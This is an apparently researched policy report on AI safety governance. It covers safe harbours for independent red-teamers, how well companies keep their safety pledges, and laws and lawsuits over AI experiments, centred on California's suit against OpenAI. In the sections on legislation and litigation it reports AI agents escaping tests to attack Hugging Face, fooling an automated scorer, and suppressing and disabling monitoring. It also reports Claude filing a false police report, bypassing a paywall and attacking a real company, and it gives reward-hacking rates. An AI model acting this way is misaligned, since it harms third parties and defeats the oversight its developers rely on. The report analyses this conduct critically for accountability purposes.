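The proposal asks companies to offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. Under the technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would give them a fair appeal if it suspended them.

This would reduce the company's control over experiments on its own product. The company has a conflict of interest, because a researcher's discovery can embarrass it or delay its plans, so reducing its control can make sense even when the concern is unsupervised research. If the company chooses who may test the model, it can favour people it expects to be friendly. Longpre and colleagues report that the fear of losing access leads some researchers to study milder problems or to share their findings only with friends. Criminals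 don't care about the terms of service, so the ban mainly deters people who would have reported what they found.

Independent researchers have found faults in released models, such as safeguards that were easier to get around in less widely used languages. Such testing poses less danger to third parties than most of the experiments described earlier, because the model is already available and a researcher who gets a harmful answer can keep it private.

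The safe harbour would keep several limits on what researchers can do. They would have to:

- test only the systems that the policy covers
- avoid disrupting services, destroying data or invading anyone's privacy
- stop if they came across other people's data, then report it and delete their copies
- report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

A company that promised not to sue could waive only its own claims, so other people could still sue. The promise would also cover only civil lawsuits, because a company cannot excuse a crime. It would not protect researchers whose agent broke into another firm's server or researchers who deceived the members of a forum.

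Criminals might claim to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues respond that protection would depend on what people did, not on what they called themselves. Someone who sold a jailbreak instead of reporting it would lose the protection. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that power for themselves.

That answer works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, while a company may need to stop a dangerous user within minutes. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Researchers without connections to these institutions might still struggle to get access, but the company would not be choosing its own critics. A company that refused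 to share this power could offer an open appeals process.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, though exactly what this covered remained unclear. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported in February 2025 that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

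Researchers who wanted to avoid the problem could download an open model, such as Meta's Llama 2, and test it on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues found that much independent testing focused on Meta's models for this reason, and on OpenAI's models because they were popular and OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Other companies' models received less scrutiny, but that does not mean they had fewer faults.

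## How well do AI companies keep their published safety promises?

Researchers who checked AI companies' best-known safety promises could confirm from public evidence that only about half had been kept. The companies may have kept some of the others without saying so, and this uncertainty affects every attempt to score them. Several companies have also rewritten promises that might have become hard to keep. The clearest case is Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

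### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, protect the weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported faults.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what the question asked, and no point if they were unclear or missing. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

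The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the listed dangers |
| Outside reporting of faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
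| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |
| Watermarking of AI-made images and audio | 92% | Companies that make neither received full marks |

The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights because it treats Palantir, a data analysis company, inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while the score sheet gives it full marks. Both averages are low, but the error shows that these percentages are less exact than they look.

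The score for outside reporting is probably too harsh. Under the White House commitment, companies could either create a new reward scheme for people who find faults in AI systems or add those systems to an existing scheme. Wang and colleagues scored these alternatives as two separate requirements, so Google received half marks for extending its existing scheme, although the commitment required nothing more. If either option counts as keeping the promise, the average rises from 34% to 50%.

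The watermarking score errs in the other direction. Among the eight companies that do make images or audio, the average was 84%.

All 16 companies had published what their models could do, but only five had published tests for severe dangers. A company has a commercial reason to advertise its model's abilities, so a promise to report them is easy to keep.

### Who published a safety framework?

In May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise at an international AI summit in Seoul. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

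METR counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025. By its list, ten of the 16 original signatories had kept the promise. The six missing from it were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The other two frameworks came from Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the original 16, so at most 12 of the 20 signatories had published one.

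This count is more reliable than most because anyone can check whether a document exists. But it doesn't measure whether companies published on time. xAI had published only a draft by the Paris deadline and released its final version in August 2025.

A company can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. Three of the 12 frameworks had no capability thresholds, which define when a model's abilities make it dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Cohere's framework focused on harms such as malware and discriminatory decisions, while most of the others dealt with catastrophes.

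### Two broader report cards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies' general safety practices twice a year. Its newest *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade the companies from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

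| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Framework by December 2025 | Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F |

The remaining two companies, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, received a D− and an F.

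Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators since that edition. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, and some did not grade every area.

The index does not really measure whether companies keep their promises, since a company that promises nothing and does nothing gets an F without breaking its word. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also concern the institute's own activities: whether the company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement organised by the institute that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Declining to sign reflects a company's politics, but is not evidence that it withholds information.

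The index is more useful where it compares a policy with what the company did. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not treated whistleblowers as their policies implied. They criticised Meta most, because it had a reasonable written policy but had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

A second report card, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on openness alone. Its 100 indicators include what data companies train on, how they test for risks and how people use their models after release. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

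Part of the fall came from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. It also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not in 2025.

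A company's openness can differ widely from its record of keeping promises. IBM scored 95 points, the highest in the transparency index's history, yet Wang and colleagues gave it zero for both red-teaming and the security of model weights, based on what it had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored best on the White House commitments but had the second-lowest transparency score of the six companies that Wan and colleagues assessed in all three editions of the index.

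### What if a careful company says nothing?

All these measures depend mainly on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true. It adds that focusing on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

The companies' promises on the White House list included a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to notice when an employee or contractor might be stealing model weights. Wang and colleagues gave a point to any company that published evidence of such a programme for its own AI models or services.

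Anthropic earned the point because its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme. Google scored zero because the researchers found no clear indication that it had one for Gemini. IBM also scored zero because, although it sells security services of this kind, it did not disclose whether it used them for its own models.

Google and IBM may well have programmes at least as good as Anthropic's. The rubric cannot detect that, as a simple example shows.

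| | The company describes its programme | The company says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The programme is good | 1 point | 0 points |
| The programme is poor | 1 point | 0 points |

A company can earn the point with one sentence about the programme in a policy document, whether or not the programme works. A careful company that keeps its security arrangements secret loses the point, which is worth a third of the score for weight security.

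Similarly, Adobe received no point for red-teaming because it said that it had red-teamed its image generator internally but did not make clear which risks it covered. Meta, by contrast, received the point for its promise to protect children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. The researchers credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. By the summer of 2026, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute was calling Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and citing a jury finding of $375 million.

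Candour can even lower a company's grade. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how it timed outside testing relative to its own staff's use of a model. It admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute criticised it for this. Companies that did not answer may have had the same problem, but they gave reviewers nothing specific to criticise.

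Wang and colleagues are aware of the flaw and defend their method by pointing out that the companies made their promises publicly. They accept that a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. But for each question about the security of model weights, at least one company could answer publicly, so the others could probably have said more.

That is a fair reason to withhold credit from a silent company, but not to conclude that it broke its promise. The 53% average is best understood as the share of promises that outsiders could confirm. The share of promises actually kept could be higher if companies do good work in private, or lower if they exaggerate some of their published claims.

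Anyone trying to establish how well AI companies keep their safety promises would need access to internal records. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report, the World Internet Conference calls for coordinated verification so that safety commitments can be "checked, compared and tracked over time". None of the evaluators now entering OpenAI will carry out such verification.

### Late and missing system cards

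The public can see whether a company has published a system card, so a missing card is easier to confirm than a missing security programme. Three releases in 2025 drew particular criticism.

| Model | Release | System card | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | It was not a frontier model |
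| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | An adviser said xAI had tested it for dangerous abilities |

Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and would publish the model card once the model was generally available. This explanation is weak, because the company had already offered the model to the public and called it its most intelligent. Calling a release experimental may warn users to expect faults, but it also gives them more reason to want the results of safety tests. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was honouring them.

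The 22-day delay was short, and nobody has shown that it caused harm. But outsiders could not check Google's testing during the first three weeks, when learning of a serious fault would have been most useful.

OpenAI had a better argument about GPT-4.1, because the White House commitments applied only to sufficiently powerful models. The version OpenAI signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 as an example. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4, but by 2025 the frontier had advanced. The September 2023 version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, so GPT-4.1 would probably have been exempt.

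The exemption makes less sense as a safety rule, because a model can be less capable than the company's best and still behave worse or reach more people. For example, ten days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI began to roll out the sycophantic ChatGPT update. In May 2025, OpenAI started a web page with safety test results for several models, including GPT-4.1, which gave outsiders some of the information a system card would have contained.

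xAI had not signed the White House commitments, though it had signed the ones in Seoul. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for releasing Grok 4 without a card. They worked for competitors, but their complaint was easy to verify. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish any results until the card appeared six weeks after the launch.

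The three companies' reporting had diverged by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute gave both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. Its reviewers considered OpenAI's testing the broadest, while Google DeepMind's model cards were somewhat less detailed than those of the other leading companies. xAI received a D−, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. xAI failed to answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began.

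Those grades cover only evidence up to June, so they predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. They also do not show how safely the companies' models behave in use, as eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

Outsiders can measure some of that behaviour without waiting for a system card. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs its own tests on released models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of tests, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

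A different test would change the comparison. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading; they succeeded only 2.3% of the time. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, has chaired the safety committee of OpenAI's board, but Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls its findings.

This kind of tracker cannot fully replace a system card, because it can show how a finished model behaves but not whether the company tested the model before release, ignored a warning or ran it internally with fewer safeguards.

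### When a company rewrites its promise

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. All 12 frameworks in METR's count allow for revision. This is reasonable, since researchers learn more about which tests work, and a rule written for the models of 2023 may make little sense in 2026. But a company's promises give outsiders little assurance if it can revise them whenever they become inconvenient.

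Anthropic's framework, published in 2023, was the first of its kind. Under the version in force in 2025, Anthropic tested whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making a biological or chemical weapon. A model that crossed a threshold needed stronger safeguards, and if Anthropic could not provide them, it was supposed to stop.

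In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, a commitment to pause unilaterally became a "consideration" of pausing that depends on what competitors do. Anthropic need not pause if it lacks a significant lead over them.

Anthropic argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also argued that the highest security standards in its old policy might be impossible for a single developer to meet without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

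Anthropic's old pledge was less firm than many people thought, because it already contained the exception that the rewrite made the normal rule. A footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without comparable protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

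Anthropic's argument is more convincing for some kinds of harm than for others. Suppose criminals want a model that can help them attack hospitals, and Anthropic and three other labs are about to offer one. If Anthropic holds its model back, the criminals can use another lab's, so the pause achieves little.

The argument is much weaker for accidents that a lab causes with its own experiments. Suppose four labs each have an independent 5% chance per year of seriously harming a third party during their tests. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 19%. If one lab stops testing, the chance falls to about 14%, even if the other three carry on. A company whose agents might break into other people's systems can reduce that risk by stopping its own tests, whatever its competitors do.

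A pledge that depends on having a lead is also likely to fail when people need it most. Under the new policy, the pledge no longer applies when the race is close. That is when a company will be tempted to accept a weak safeguard, because it can't wait as easily as one far ahead of its rivals.

One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute wants Anthropic to restore the pledge, but it gave the company's framework a B−, the best grade of the nine. The framework's new version provides for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and of whether the company follows its own procedures. Such reviews could be worth more than a promise to pause that nobody could check, if the company acts on the findings.

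Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after the change. The timing does not show that the old policy would have stopped the model, and Anthropic did restrict who could use it. In August the company also paused some of its riskiest training for several weeks, although its new policy had weakened the obligation to pause. A company can evidently be cautious without having promised to be, but outsiders then have to rely on its judgement at the time, which a written pledge was supposed to make unnecessary.

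Other companies have also loosened their commitments. According to the institute, OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind has effectively dropped the pause commitments in its earlier versions, and Meta has weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

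Rewriting promises can also make a company look more reliable. A company that keeps eight of its ten promises scores 80%. If it then withdraws the two it broke, its score rises to 100%, although its work hasn't changed. Anyone who measures promise-keeping therefore needs to compare each version of a policy with earlier ones and count withdrawn promises separately from kept ones.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the institute, a pause under these proposals would begin only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. The proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

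If AI companies paused together, the least careful lab would not gain the lead, so a pledge to pause if others do has a purpose. But if every company waits for the others, they can all keep the pledge without ever pausing. To make it testable, the companies would have to agree in advance on what would trigger a pause and on an outsider to judge whether that had happened. Even then, a company could withdraw unless a law made the pledge binding.

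## What do laws and courts require of AI experiments?

As of December 2026, neither California nor the European Union requires a lab to get permission before training a dangerous model or testing one for hacking ability. Both require the largest developers to manage severe risks and report some accidents, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. But these laws cover releasing a model in more detail than testing one, and California's reporting duty probably does not cover most of the known break-ins of 2026. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, it relied on much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

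| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
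| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Before an experiment

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

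Developers must also follow their frameworks, so a company that promises to monitor its evaluations can break the law by failing to do so. But each company writes its own framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company can therefore limit what it must comply with by promising little. It can also weaken its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

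New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and also covers tests and internal use mainly through the company's own framework. Legislators first passed a version that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so it might not apply to a lab that deliberately tests an unreleased agent on the live internet. A lab whose agent escapes by accident has a better claim to the exemption, although the escape may do more harm than a deliberate test.

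The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including development, and can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

None of these laws creates an equivalent of the institutional review board, which can stop a university study before it begins. Regulators learn about an AI experiment from the company, often afterwards.

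### While a model is in use inside the company

California's law is stronger on internal deployment. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so the duty can apply to a prototype the company never means to sell, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

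Under the EU's AI Act, a model that a company uses only for internal processes generally does not count as being on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A lab could therefore argue that the Act does not cover a research prototype. Regulators could reasonably reply that it does if the prototype helps to train a commercial model, but the boundary is unclear.

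SB 53 also bars developers from punishing some employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators, so if the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had told METR about such a danger, this part of SB 53 would not have protected them for doing so.

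### At release

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

California's law would probably have prevented the delays to the system cards for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had called its Gemini release experimental, but the law's definition of release has no exception for experimental products. The definition covers making a model available to a third party for use, but not giving it to someone mainly to evaluate it, so a developer can still send a model to a testing contractor without publishing anything.

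Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from their reports if they explain what kind of information they removed. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### After an incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The term is narrow, as the Hugging Face attack shows.

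| What counts as a critical safety incident in California | Does the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury | No known injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | No known injuries |
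| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth category excludes evaluations designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion may not apply. The agents tried to fool the automated scorer, but a lawyer could dispute whether a scorer is a control and whether the episode showed a large enough increase in catastrophic risk.

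A later finding may fit better. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The public cannot easily find out whether OpenAI reported either case to the state, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the state must publish annual summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymised and aggregated.

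Under SB 53, developers report incidents to public authorities, not to the owner of the affected system. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that searches its records slowly can still report on time. Developers do not have to report less serious incidents, such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Europe defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to property and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. The code of practice gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market when it took part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI may have had a duty to report that part of the incident.

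The penalties also differ greatly. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation. Such a fine could cost the company less than the safeguard it skipped. The law firm also notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. SB 1047, an earlier California bill with larger penalties, would have required developers to take steps against such misuse, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

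### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

A company that breaks the accord therefore faces no penalty under it, and a third party whose systems an agent damages cannot use the accord as grounds to sue. An outside auditor could still be useful, particularly one who checks whether staff follow the company's own rules. But an auditor working under a voluntary agreement depends on the company's cooperation and cannot compel it to produce records, as a regulator can.

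A state can sue a company for misleading people if the company tells the public that it monitors its experiments and then does not do so, even if the promise was voluntary. California's case against OpenAI is partly of this kind. The risk of such a suit may lead companies to keep their promises or to promise less.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), and names the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group as defendants.

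The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, yet deliberately removed their safeguards during training and experiments. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw these sessions. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

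California's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that OpenAI's assurances were fraudulent under this law, the state would need to prove that they were likely to deceive people, but not that OpenAI meant to.

The wording of those assurances will matter, because OpenAI monitored much of its agents' activity but not the evaluations that led to the attack. It could truthfully have said that it monitored "many" of its agents, but not that it monitored all risky experiments. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

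The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI would presumably want the court to consider the value of testing as a whole. Measuring whether a model can hack is valuable, but the state can reasonably argue that leaving out the monitor adds little to that value.

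California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition and give up the resulting profits. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation.

| If the court counted each | Number | Total for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
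| Agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Recorded action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Misled customer, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement, so the last method has some precedent. The million customers are hypothetical, and nobody has yet proved a violation.

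The court order could matter more than the money, because a judge could require monitoring or independent checks and punish OpenAI for disobeying. No one can enforce a voluntary pause that way, and outsiders had no say in whether OpenAI's pause was long enough. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

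### What are the "80 incidents"?

The most widely quoted figure in the case, 80 incidents, is easy to misread because the complaint, Bonta and his office each describe it differently. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that his office went further and described the attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents".

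Those phrases have different meanings. The 80 are the company's own reports of lost control, and nobody has confirmed that all of them were cyberattacks. An agent that sends a forbidden message to another agent may be out of control without accessing anyone else's computer.

The figure is still significant because, as KPBS notes, it is higher than both the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly and the number outside researchers had found. But OpenAI has not said how many tests it ran, so the figure can't be converted to a rate, and it does not show how many of the 80 affected third parties.

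California says it cannot supply these details because OpenAI has refused to provide them. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. If the subpoena entitles California to the full list, a court could order OpenAI to provide it, which may be one of the suit's most useful results whoever wins.

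### Is OpenAI being singled out?

In public, OpenAI has mainly answered that California "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The complaint about unfair treatment has some basis, because agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into other companies and California has not sued those labs over it. A court order that bound only OpenAI could put it at a disadvantage against labs with similar problems. But the Hugging Face attack was the most serious known case, so the state has a reason to start with it.

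Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued a wider group of developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that none of these developers has a reliable way to control its systems. They cite an incident in which Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to get vote-count data from the state of Georgia.

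Under the Unfair Competition Law, the private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, while California's Attorney General can sue on the public's behalf without showing such a loss. The private plaintiffs' claim is also broader, because they object to how the whole industry develops its models, whereas California can point to a particular test environment and missed warnings.

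Saying that everyone has the same problem is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt sensible precautions. By the same reasoning, if every lab ran dangerous agents without adequate monitoring, they could all have been careless.

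### Who intended to break in?

Criminal law is harder to apply to these cases, because offences such as hacking require a person to act intentionally or knowingly. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. California's hacking law requires a person to act knowingly, and Pennsylvania's law on false reports applies to people who knowingly give the police false information.

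Nobody is known to have intended for OpenAI's experiment to enter Hugging Face's systems or for Anthropic's to report an invented murder. In the tests where Claude attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional one, the testers wanted it to break into a target, but they believed the target was part of the exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and continued the attack. If an employee had done the same, prosecutors could have charged the employee and, in some circumstances, the employer. But a court cannot convict a model, and the law has no settled way to attribute a model's apparent knowledge to its developer.

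A prosecutor could try to show that the staff deliberately avoided learning the truth. American courts can treat such wilful blindness as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI staff knew before the attack that agents had reached the internet and taken over an internal system. That is good evidence that staff were careless, but much weaker evidence that anyone knew the agents would enter another company's computers.

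SB 53 shows one way to write a law for this problem without requiring anyone to decide what the model intended. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. But the definition only helps to determine which risks companies must manage and report, and it covers only risks of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

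Civil law offers a more practical route. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that they are not liable because the system caused the harm autonomously. Bonta took the same position when he announced the suit, rejecting the notion "that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

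### What would a plaintiff have to prove?

In a public nuisance case, the court asks whether the defendant's conduct substantially and unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, so California does not have to show that OpenAI meant to attack anyone. A factory that leaks fumes over a town can be a public nuisance even if its owner never wanted a leak.

The state has to show that enough people are affected. Hugging Face is one company, and its customers seem to have lost little. California therefore relies heavily on the danger of future attacks, arguing that almost anything that uses a computer or the internet could be at risk. OpenAI can reply that a possible attack is not yet an interference, and that its new safeguards have removed much of the danger. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI has also called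 the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world, which will make any similar incident harder to describe as unforeseeable.

Courts have ruled both ways in earlier nuisance cases. California courts held three paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Two years later, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that the state had extended nuisance law too far. OpenAI's case differs from both because its agents acted directly on other people's systems, while the paint and painkillers caused harm after the companies had sold them.

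Negligence is the more obvious claim for a company harmed by an agent. The company would have to prove that the lab owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a loss. Hugging Face would find much of the evidence on precautions in OpenAI's published chronology, which includes the decision to restart the evaluations.

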